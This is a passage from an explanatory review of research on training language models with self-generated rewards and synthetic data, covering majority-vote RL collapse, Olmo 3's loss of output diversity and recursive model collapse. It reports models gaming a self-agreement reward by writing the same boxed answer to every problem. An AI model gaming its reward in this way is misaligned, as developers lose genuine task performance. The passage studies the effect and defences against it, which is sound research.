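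The model can still change its answer to a problem that gives no signal, because updates from other problems change the same parameters. Ye and colleagues use this to prove that collapse is a stable end point of training. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a bias term that all problems share. When an answer wins a vote, the update raises its bias, which makes it more likely on every other problem. It then wins more votes there. Once all samples agree, the updates stop, and any rare answer that differs from the majority gets a negative advantage. The proof assumes that the KL penalty is too weak to outweigh the reward, and it doesn't show that every run ends in collapse.

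The assumption about the penalty is realistic at common settings. Suppose the starting model, after reasoning to a different result, would write 1 in the box with probability one in a million. Always writing 1 there adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to the divergence from the starting model. At Ye and colleagues' penalty strength of 0.005, this reduces the reward by 0.07, while agreement can add up to 1.

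Total KL is also an unreliable warning sign. Shafayat and colleagues saw it jump as accuracy collapsed. In Ye and colleagues' majority-vote run, however, it stayed low because the change was concentrated in the few tokens that make up the answer. A developer could instead count how many different answers the model gives across a batch of problems, which needs no answer key.

### Stopping early, storing the labels and choosing easier problems

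Shafayat and colleagues tested three defences. One was early stopping, for which they held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, to find the best point in training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the chosen model was close to its best on all of them. Early stopping preserves the gains made up to the peak but can't extend them, and it requires some known answers.

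Storing the labels before training removes the reward for giving the same answer to every problem. Each label was the original model's majority answer, and training rewarded agreement with it. A model that always wrote 1 would earn a reward only where the stored answer was 1. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to SRT's. The stored labels keep all the original model's mistakes, but updating them during training brought no clear benefit in this comparison.

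Storing labels takes some extra compute. If the original model also generates 32 answers per problem, labelling adds 2N FLOP per token to the usual 10N for reinforcement learning. This increases compute by 20% for one pass over the problems, or about 7% for three.

The third defence was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues chose these problems either by the original model's accuracy, which requires true answers, or by how often its answers agreed, which needs only the model's own answers. They call this curriculum learning, although the model never moved on to the harder problems. The model didn't collapse in three passes through the easy problems, which take as many training steps as one pass through the full set, and it performed about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. The larger Qwen model didn't collapse on the easy problems either.

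This result may only show that collapse was delayed. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, so most groups of answers were nearly unanimous and gave little training signal. Shafayat and colleagues accept that longer training could still cause a collapse. Similarly, they suggest that training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 caused no collapse because the model settled on one answer to each problem and then had little left to learn.

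### Masking the answer from the update

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues published OM-GRPO, which still calculates the reward from the final answers but leaves the tokens inside the answer box out of the update, so the reward can directly reinforce only the text around them. The method also softens the vote by rewarding each answer with its share of the group. In a group of 16 with 10 votes for 36 and four for 42, the rewards are 0.625 and 0.25, so the majority answer still earns more even when it is wrong.

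The researchers trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight answers to each, and averaged their scores over nine tests of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote, best checkpoint | OM-GRPO | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
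| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Ye and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint for the majority-vote column, so those scores already include the benefit of early stopping. OM-GRPO's advantage over them is modest, and removing only the mask lowered the scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The main benefit of OM-GRPO is that a developer doesn't need true answers to decide when to stop training. OM-GRPO stayed stable over ten passes. In a separate run with Qwen3-14B-Base, majority voting peaked at 79.8% on validation problems and ended at 75.1%, while OM-GRPO ended at 80.3%.

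The best evidence that the answer tokens cause the collapse comes from partial masking. When these tokens received a quarter of the usual reward signal, training stayed stable. With half, accuracy gradually fell, and with three-quarters it collapsed quickly. Ye and colleagues also tried three reward models that score reasoning as a substitute for masking, but with all three, accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% or less within 40 steps.

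Ye and colleagues also give a proof that masking prevents collapse, but it relies on a doubtful assumption. The proof shows that the reward can't directly raise the probability of tokens in the box. It then assumes that a model could only force agreement by changing a fixed fraction of a long chain of reasoning, which would lead to a large KL penalty. But a model could change only a few tokens by writing "so the answer is 1" just before the box, or it could skip the reasoning, as Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model did. The case for masking therefore rests on the experiments, in which final answers stayed about as varied as in training with true answers.

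Masking takes almost no compute, but the full method took 57% more time per step than majority voting. Most of the extra time went on prompting the model with pairs of its own solutions and asking for a short answer each time, which turns eight votes into 64. The extra votes raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average by less than a point, within the margins of error. Sampling 64 full solutions instead took 3.6 times as long as the paired method and did no better than sampling 16. More votes give a more reliable estimate of the model's most common answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

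### Filtering by known answers

An answer key prevents a model from earning a reward by agreeing with itself. Several methods use one to filter the model's own solutions before supervised fine-tuning. An early method, ReST, filtered with a learned reward model, which is itself a proxy. ReST-EM (2023) uses known answers instead. It treats training as expectation-maximisation, alternating between two steps. First, the model generates solutions and the filter keeps the correct ones. The developer then fine-tunes the base model on this fixed set, and the fine-tuned model generates the solutions for the next round.

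In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) continue training the latest model instead of returning to the base model. In each round, the model writes ten solutions to every training problem and trains on a sample of the correct ones, at most one per problem. The new solutions replace the old set, so the gains can't come from a growing dataset. The table shows accuracy on 500 GSM8K questions for two sizes of Gemma 2. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@20 is the share of questions that at least one of 20 answers gets right.

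| Round | 2B pass@1 | 2B pass@20 | 9B pass@1 | 9B pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 76.0% | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% | – | – |

The first round produced two-thirds of the smaller model's gain and over nine-tenths of the larger model's. The last gain, 0.7 points, amounts to only three or four questions. Pass@20 hardly changed after the first round, so later rounds mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. On programming problems from CodeContests, the 9B model improved from 5.1% to 7.9% over three rounds, while the 2B model improved only from 0.9% to 1.1% over four.

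Filtering made a clear difference. Training the 2B model on 2,000 unfiltered solutions raised pass@1 to only 45.1% and lowered pass@20 to 71.6%. With 6,000 human-written solutions, pass@1 was 44.0%, but pass@20 reached 85.6%, higher than with any of the synthetic sets. Formatting may explain some of the synthetic solutions' advantage in pass@1, because the test required an exact match.

Each round produces about 75,000 solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, or about ten per problem, and keeps 2,000. For a model with N parameters, generation takes about 75N FLOP per token kept, while training takes 6N. Sampling one solution per problem would cut generation by 90% and, at the small model's starting accuracy, still give about 3,100 correct solutions.

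### Problems and labels from another model

In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.5% to 91.7%, starting from only a definition of the task. GPT-4o chose search terms, wrote problems based on the retrieved passages and answered each problem several times. The most frequent answer became the label. This method also labels problems by agreement among answers, but the answers come from a stronger model and the labels stay fixed while the student trains, much like Shafayat and colleagues' stored labels.

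The base model then attempted the problems, and GPT-4o wrote harder versions of those the base model solved and easier versions of those it didn't. From all of these, Guo and colleagues selected the 500 problems with the lowest success rates above zero. This avoids problems the base model always solves, which give no signal, and problems it never solves, some of which may have wrong labels.

With 500 human-written problems, the same training reached 91.2%, and with the whole human-written set it reached 92.1%. With only 100 synthetic problems, it reached 85.5%. Such a small dataset can't teach much new mathematics, so most of the gain probably comes from making better use of what the model already knew. The results in medicine support this, as accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 53.0% to 61.9%, but GPT-4o scored 91.5%.

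All these methods still use outside information, though some need much less than others.

| Method | Source of the problems | What determines the reward or filter |
|---|---|---|
| SRT | Existing datasets | The current model's majority |
| Stored labels | Existing datasets | The original model's majority |
| OM-GRPO | Existing datasets | The current model's share of votes |
| Think, Prune, Train | Existing datasets | Known answers or program tests |
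| Synthetic Data RL | GPT-4o, a task definition and retrieved passages | GPT-4o's majority |

### Models that write their own problems

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as a model improves, because its samples agree more often. If the model solves a problem 50% of the time, 16 samples will almost never be unanimous. At a 95% solve rate, all 16 agree in 44% of groups, and at 99%, they agree in 85%. A model that could keep writing problems at the right difficulty would avoid this.

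Guo and colleagues came close to this by replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model they were training. The trained model reached 89.8% on GSM8K, one point above the model that generated its problems. However, the instruction-tuned model had already received further training and may have seen problems from the test datasets.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), as Shafayat and colleagues describe it, one model writes coding problems of suitable difficulty, solves them and trains on the results. A separate program checks the solutions by running the code. This provides information from outside the model, so the model can't change the result by agreeing with itself. However, a problem can have a correct solution without being useful or different from earlier ones, so the model could still narrow its training to a few kinds of program.

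It is unclear how long such gains last. Guo and colleagues wrote one set of problems and did not repeat the process with the improved model. They also note that evaluations of self-play without external data have been limited to mathematics and code, where answers are unusually easy to check.

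## Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Like reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model's answers much more alike, and in 2022 many observers confused the effects of the two.

The model was text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's early instruction-following models. When a user asked "are bugs real?", it nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question. Janus (2022) found in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that the model often gave the next token in such replies a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97. The older model davinci, which had no instruction training, spread its choices fairly evenly.

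Raising the temperature did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. A higher temperature evens out all the probabilities, so it makes unsuitable words more likely as well as sensible alternatives. Suppose the model gives one word 99.9%, a sensible alternative 0.01%, and 50,000 unsuitable words the remaining 0.09% between them. At a temperature of 1.9, the unsuitable words together get 81% and the sensible alternative only 0.15%.

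Janus and many others blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then learned that OpenAI had not used it for this model. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and model samples that had scored highly, and used reinforcement learning only for its successor, text-davinci-003. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97.

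A commenter on the follow-up objected that the successor's poems were more alike than those of text-davinci-002, and that uncertainty about the next token is a poor measure of this. The commenter's example was an OpenAI model that researchers had accidentally overtrained to write positive text. Its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt, but the words leading up to it could still vary. The highly scored samples may also have come from models trained with reinforcement learning, in which case fine-tuning only copied those models' habits. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI had not published the training data.

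### Three routes from the same base model

Ai2 released Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from every stage of post-training. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings.

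The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces from the teachers QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Ai2 then trained both lines with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. It made a third group, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

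| Semantic diversity, as a share of the base model's | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | – | – | 93% |

The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT and almost none afterwards. The Instruct line was 38% less diverse than the base model after SFT and lost another 23 points during DPO. SFT alone can therefore remove most of a model's variety, as text-davinci-002's uniform answers had suggested.

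For the Instruct line, SFT restored some variety. Ai2 started from the Think checkpoint that had already been through SFT, and the further round of SFT raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the average distance between answers rose from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. But on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions about format, the distance fell further, from 0.191 to 0.172.

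The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model. The same method raised diversity by 4 points in the Think line and lowered it by 5 in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty let the Think models recover kinds of answer that earlier stages had suppressed. The Instruct models were also trained without a KL penalty, so its absence alone can't explain the increase.

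RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models had changed little from the base model, which made its variety easier to keep. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, and a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. On general requests from the Alpaca dataset, one RL-Zero model beat the base model in 77% of comparisons, but its diversity there fell by half. Improvement doesn't always narrow the output, though. A longer run on code raised accuracy on the HumanEval programming test from 1.6% to 66.5% with no loss of overall diversity.

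### Varied wording, similar meaning

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording separately by counting the distinct sequences of one to five words across the 16 answers and comparing that count with the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary. The contrast was clearest on WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story prompts.

| Measure on story prompts | Base | Final Think model |
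|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Average semantic distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (effective number of stories out of 16) | 6.9 | 2.6 |

The stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied. For example, every story about a lighthouse might have a lonely keeper who finds an old letter and forgives his brother. If the names, images and sentences differ, the stories share few runs of words, but their embeddings still lie close together. Sampling can vary the wording at every token, but most of those variations can lead back to the same plot.

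The wording score may have risen partly because base models often get stuck repeating sentences, which lowers their score even when the 16 stories are about different things. At its recommended temperature of 1.0, instead of the 0.6 used in the main experiment, the base model's score was 0.36.

On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity. A separate model checked whether pairs of answers supported or contradicted each other. A score above 1 meant that contradiction was more common. The final Think model scored 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions among the Think model's similar-sounding answers reflected different positions or just inconsistency.

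Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning makes the Think models' answers uniform. They started each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points, but the answers were no more varied. They conclude that removing the reasoning never restores diversity, and that the collapse is in the model's parameters.

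Their own results for summaries don't fit this conclusion. On Reddit posts, turning off reasoning doubled the final Think model's semantic distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also became much worse, and the judge preferred them to reference summaries only 13% of the time, down from 38%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have been among bad summaries.

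### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

Some loss of variety is welcome. If a shop's chatbot used to give five different deadlines for returns and now always gives the correct one, it has become more useful. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. The loss that also appears among correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing mistakes.

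By their calculation, real narrowing made up 83% of the lost variety on IFEval, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval. IFEval's instructions about format allow an enormous number of correct answers, so a model can lose many of them without making a mistake. On HumanEval, the base model was wrong so often that most of its variety was among wrong answers.

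The exact shares are uncertain. The average distances in the paper's appendix give higher values for the final Think model.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct answers | Think, all answers | Think, correct answers | Share of loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 65% |

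On MBPP, for example, the total loss is 0.202 and the loss among correct answers is 0.132, or 65% of the total. IFEval is well above MBPP in both sets of figures, but the two sets lead to different conclusions about whether most of the loss on MBPP was harmless. The measure also covers only problems with at least two correct answers. The base model solves fewer problems than the Think model, so its average covers a different and probably easier set.

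A comparison of program structure supports the higher figure for MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues broke each correct program into its syntactic parts and measured the distance between two programs by how few parts they shared. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the final Think model. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

### What the lost variety bought

Quality improved greatly. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56% to 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On IFEval it rose from 45% to 79% for Think and 82% for Instruct. The judge preferred each final model's stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

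These totals don't show how much quality each loss of variety bought. The Instruct line's individual stages give a better idea.

| Task and stage | Change in quality | Change in semantic distance |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum), DPO | preferred to reference summaries: 52% to 94% | 0.282 to 0.083 |
| Stories, DPO and reinforcement learning | preferred to base model: 93% to 97% | 0.276 to 0.202 |
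| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | accuracy: 77% to 80% | 0.141 to 0.078 |

For news summaries, a large loss of variety came with a large improvement, and few readers want 16 different summaries of the same article. For stories, SFT had already brought most of the improvement, and the last four points of win rate came with the loss of over a quarter of the remaining variety. On GSM8K, a three-point gain in accuracy came with a 45% loss of variety. A developer who needs varied output may therefore be better off with an earlier checkpoint.

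Higher quality also doesn't always come with a greater loss of diversity. On Reddit posts, the final Instruct model won 78% of comparisons with reference summaries and kept 59% of the base model's diversity, while the final Think model won 38% and kept 46%.

The story win rates probably understate the harm from repetition, because the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared individual stories. The base model is also easy to beat because it has not been trained to follow instructions.

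### How far the data explains the difference

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to avoid training on only one or two teachers. Their evidence is suggestive, but the Think and Instruct lines differ in more than the number of teachers. Only the Think data contains reasoning traces, and the subjects and formats differ too. The Instruct line also started from a Think checkpoint, so its 62% after SFT reflects two rounds of training. Starting from the base model might have given a higher or lower figure.

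All the models had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Karouzos and colleagues also used only one sampling setting, with a temperature of 0.6. This setting lowered the base model's semantic diversity by about 11% compared with its recommended setting, which is too little to explain a loss of 62%. They didn't run this check on the other models.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the effect of the number of generators more directly. They took the questions from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 human-written questions and answers, and had models write new answers. In one version, a Llama 3.1 model wrote all the answers, and in another, the questions were divided among four models of similar size from different developers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version and on the original human answers.

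Schaffelder and Gatt's main measure was perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. They used the original Llama models to compute the perplexity of the answers that each fine-tuned model wrote. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were on average as unpredictable as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

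| Source of the training answers | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One generator | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four generators | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

(The generators in each column were of a similar size to the student.)

Using four generators instead of one closed only about 9% of the gap to human data. With much larger generators, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it closed about 20% for the larger student.

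Even this small gain may not be a gain in variety. The single generator was always a Llama 3.1 model, so the student trained on text from its own family, which the original Llama could already predict well. Answers from Qwen alone might have raised the perplexity just as much, because they would have been less familiar, but Schaffelder and Gatt never used a model from another family as the only generator. A more useful result is that students trained on answers from four generators predicted human-written answers better than students trained on answers from one, so the mixed data was at least a closer substitute for human text.

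### Whether different companies' models are different sources

Adding teachers helps less if they give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them using sentence embeddings. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose descriptions of the same iPhone cases shared whole phrases.

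Jiang and colleagues don't know the cause. They suggest that companies may use overlapping data, or that some models may have trained on text from others. In the second case, a dataset from several teachers could repeat one teacher's patterns several times.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how alike two answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues give a reference value of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, which they acknowledge isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The lowest average similarity between models, 0.71, is therefore about what two answers expressing different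 ideas would score.

Some convergence remains, because the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, which compared time to a river and to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled a larger set of the same team's answers and found the river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, with many other comparisons in the rest. They dispute that there are two groups but accept that one idea dominates.

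They also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics, so the example makes models look more uniform than they usually are. They argue that a better prompt can bring out more of the rarer comparisons, because these already appear with an ordinary prompt. In their test, prompting raised measured diversity. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied.

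Before generating a large dataset, a developer can check for this overlap by sampling a few hundred answers from each candidate teacher and comparing the Vendi score of the mixture with each teacher's own score at the same sample size. The comparison would show whether an extra teacher adds variety.

### The cost to someone who samples many answers

A chatbot user who sees only one reply to a question loses nothing if other replies would have been the same, but sampling several answers helps only if they differ. On GSM8K, taking the majority of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to 80%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. Users of the Think model are still better off, since a single answer from it is right 93% of the time.

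Karouzos and colleagues also compared two models with almost the same accuracy on algebra problems, about 49%. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for an RL-Zero model and by 7 for the Think model without its reasoning. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse. This fits the idea that variety makes voting more useful, although the two models also differed in other ways.

Variety may matter more when a program can check the answers, because only one of 16 attempts has to be right. The table shows the share of problems solved with one attempt and with 16.

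| Task | Base, 1 → 16 attempts | Instruct, 1 → 16 attempts | Think, 1 → 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2% → 14% | 81% → 98% | 88% → 96% |
| MATH, algebra | 50% → 76% | 71% → 81% | 77% → 79% |
| MATH, geometry | 21% → 50% | 43% → 63% | 51% → 60% |
| MBPP | 24% → 54% | 38% → 53% | 44% → 58% |

Think is better than Instruct with one attempt on all four tasks, but Instruct overtakes it with 16 attempts on three of them. On HumanEval, about a third of the problems that Think fails at first remain unsolved after 16 attempts, compared with a tenth for Instruct. Instruct's lead after 16 attempts is only about four problems out of 164 on HumanEval, while on geometry it is about 17 out of 479. Semantic diversity doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the final Think model's geometry answers were slightly more varied than Instruct's. On MBPP, the base model with 16 attempts slightly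 outperforms Instruct, so post-training there mostly made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve more problems.

Best-of-n sampling also depends on variety. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Halving the standard deviation halves that gain, but generating and scoring the answers takes the same compute. Semantic distance doesn't measure the spread in quality, so we can't tell from the Olmo 3 figures how much of this gain was lost.

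On TruthfulQA, where a model's most common answer is often a misconception, voting lowered accuracy. The final Think model was right 8.6% of the time with one answer and 6.9% with a majority vote over 16 answers. The base model also got worse, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so post-training isn't the only cause.

Judging by the Vendi scores for stories, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many samples from the final Think model as from the base model to get the same number of distinct stories. The base model's stories are usually worse, so a quality filter would reject more of them. If the filter removes stories evenly across plots, the base model loses its advantage once its acceptance rate falls below about 38% of the Think model's.

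## Training each model on the last one's output

Olmo 3 lost much of its variety in a single round of post-training. Model collapse builds up more slowly, as each model learns from text the previous one wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which repeated this cycle with a small language model.

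### The experiment with OPT-125M

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated the process with each new model, and the published examples run to generation nine.

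On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles (lower is better). When later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. The paper doesn't explain why this range starts at 20 when the first model scored 34, so the rise is more informative than the exact values. Even at 28, the models had kept much of what they learned from the articles.

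In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. However, these models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the drop was small.

Most of the text became more predictable to the model trained on real articles, but some became so strange that this model would never have produced it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 wrote about church architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

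Two features of the design affect how far the results apply. Every generation received real Wikipedia text as prompts, which probably slowed the decline. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This favours common text in every generation, which probably sped up the decline.

### How resampling loses rare items

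Rare content can disappear even if every model fits its training data perfectly. Imagine a model that learns customer questions by counting how often each one appears. In the real distribution, the question about shipping a cello to Greenland has a probability of 0.001. A sample of 1,000 questions contains it once on average, but the chance that it is missing is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model refitted to a sample without the question gives it a probability of zero, so no later generation can bring it back. If the question appears once, its probability stays at 0.001 and it is just as likely to be lost in the next generation. By this arithmetic, the question is lost by the second generation in about 53% of cases, by the fifth in 73% and by the tenth in 84%.

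The questions that survive become more common, because each question's average probability stays at 0.001 even counting the cases in which it has fallen to zero. If the shop started with 1,000 equally rare questions, about 160 would remain after ten generations, and they would be on average about six times as common as before.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculate how fast overall diversity falls. Let D be the probability that two random draws from a model are different. If a model has learned from n samples, two draws from it copy the same sample with probability 1/n and therefore match. Otherwise, they copy two independent draws from the previous model. After m generations,

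D_m = (1 − 1/n)^m × D₀

With 1,000 samples per generation, D falls by only 1% over ten generations and takes about 693 generations to halve. A developer tracking D would see almost no change while five-sixths of the rare questions disappeared. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

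Under pure resampling, only one item is left in the end, and each item's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. Seddik and colleagues prove that reaching that point takes between roughly n and n² generations on average, where n is the number of samples per generation. Their simulations suggest it takes close to n. In their language model, n counts only the samples that follow one context, so it can be small even in a huge dataset.

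Unlike a model that only counts, a real language model gives some probability to text it has never seen, so a lost question could return. Real models also make new mistakes, which later models learn. Resampling alone can't explain the jackrabbits, because it never produces anything new. Shumailov and colleagues identify two further sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may fit it badly.

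### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing the original

The main criticism of the *Nature* experiment is that developers don't usually throw away their original data. Old web pages remain available when new ones appear, so training sets grow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of replacing the data and of adding to it.

In "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?", Gerstgrasser et al. (2024) trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset of the same size for training the next. When the new dataset replaced the earlier data, the error on test stories rose over the generations for every model size and both sampling temperatures. It rose faster at the lower temperature, which favours common text. When the new stories were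 added to the earlier data, the error stayed the same or fell.

Adding data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers tried purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which shows that keeping the original stories mattered. Those stories, from the TinyStories dataset, were also synthetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, and they are much simpler than most human text.

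Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that accumulating data limits the error in linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data with random noise. If each generation's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the i-th dataset makes up 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise then moves the fit 1/i as much as it would under replacement, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total added error stays within about 1.64 times what the first round adds, however many generations follow.

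| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Add to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

(Each value is the error as a multiple of the first generation's.)

In the last row, only 1% of the training set is original by generation 100, but the error is still within the limit. The method does not require labelling or removing the synthetic data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

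The limit depends on the kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove in *When Models Don't Collapse* that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They construct other cases, without those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the original data is kept. Models can also lose rare content while their error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, the error rose only slowly, but the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

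Accumulation takes more compute because later models train on more data. If each generation makes one pass through everything so far, ten generations process 55 datasets' worth of text rather than 10. A developer could instead discard the old data and generate much more each time, but this may take even more compute. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example where every fit has a small bias and the dataset must grow faster than the square of the generation number, which would make the tenth dataset over 100 times as large as the first.

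### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse, which can occur even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic.

Their main proof also uses linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. For a large dataset, the error is approximately

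σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of examples, d the number of input variables, σ² the noise in the labels and p the synthetic share. The last quantity, c², measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. The fitted model lands a fraction p of the way from the real relationship to the synthetic one, and squaring that distance gives p²c². More data shrinks the σ²d/n term but not the p²c² term, so the error can't fall below p²c².

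With 1% synthetic data, this minimum is very low. The table shows the number of examples at which the mismatch causes as much error as the noise, for σ² = c² = 1 and d = 100.

| Synthetic share | Minimum error | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 |

"Collapse" here therefore means that improvement stops, though the model may still be useful. Dohmatob and colleagues observed such a plateau in small networks that recognised handwritten digits. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, they found that moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed improvement. They expected an eventual plateau but did not observe one.

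### Why both results can be true

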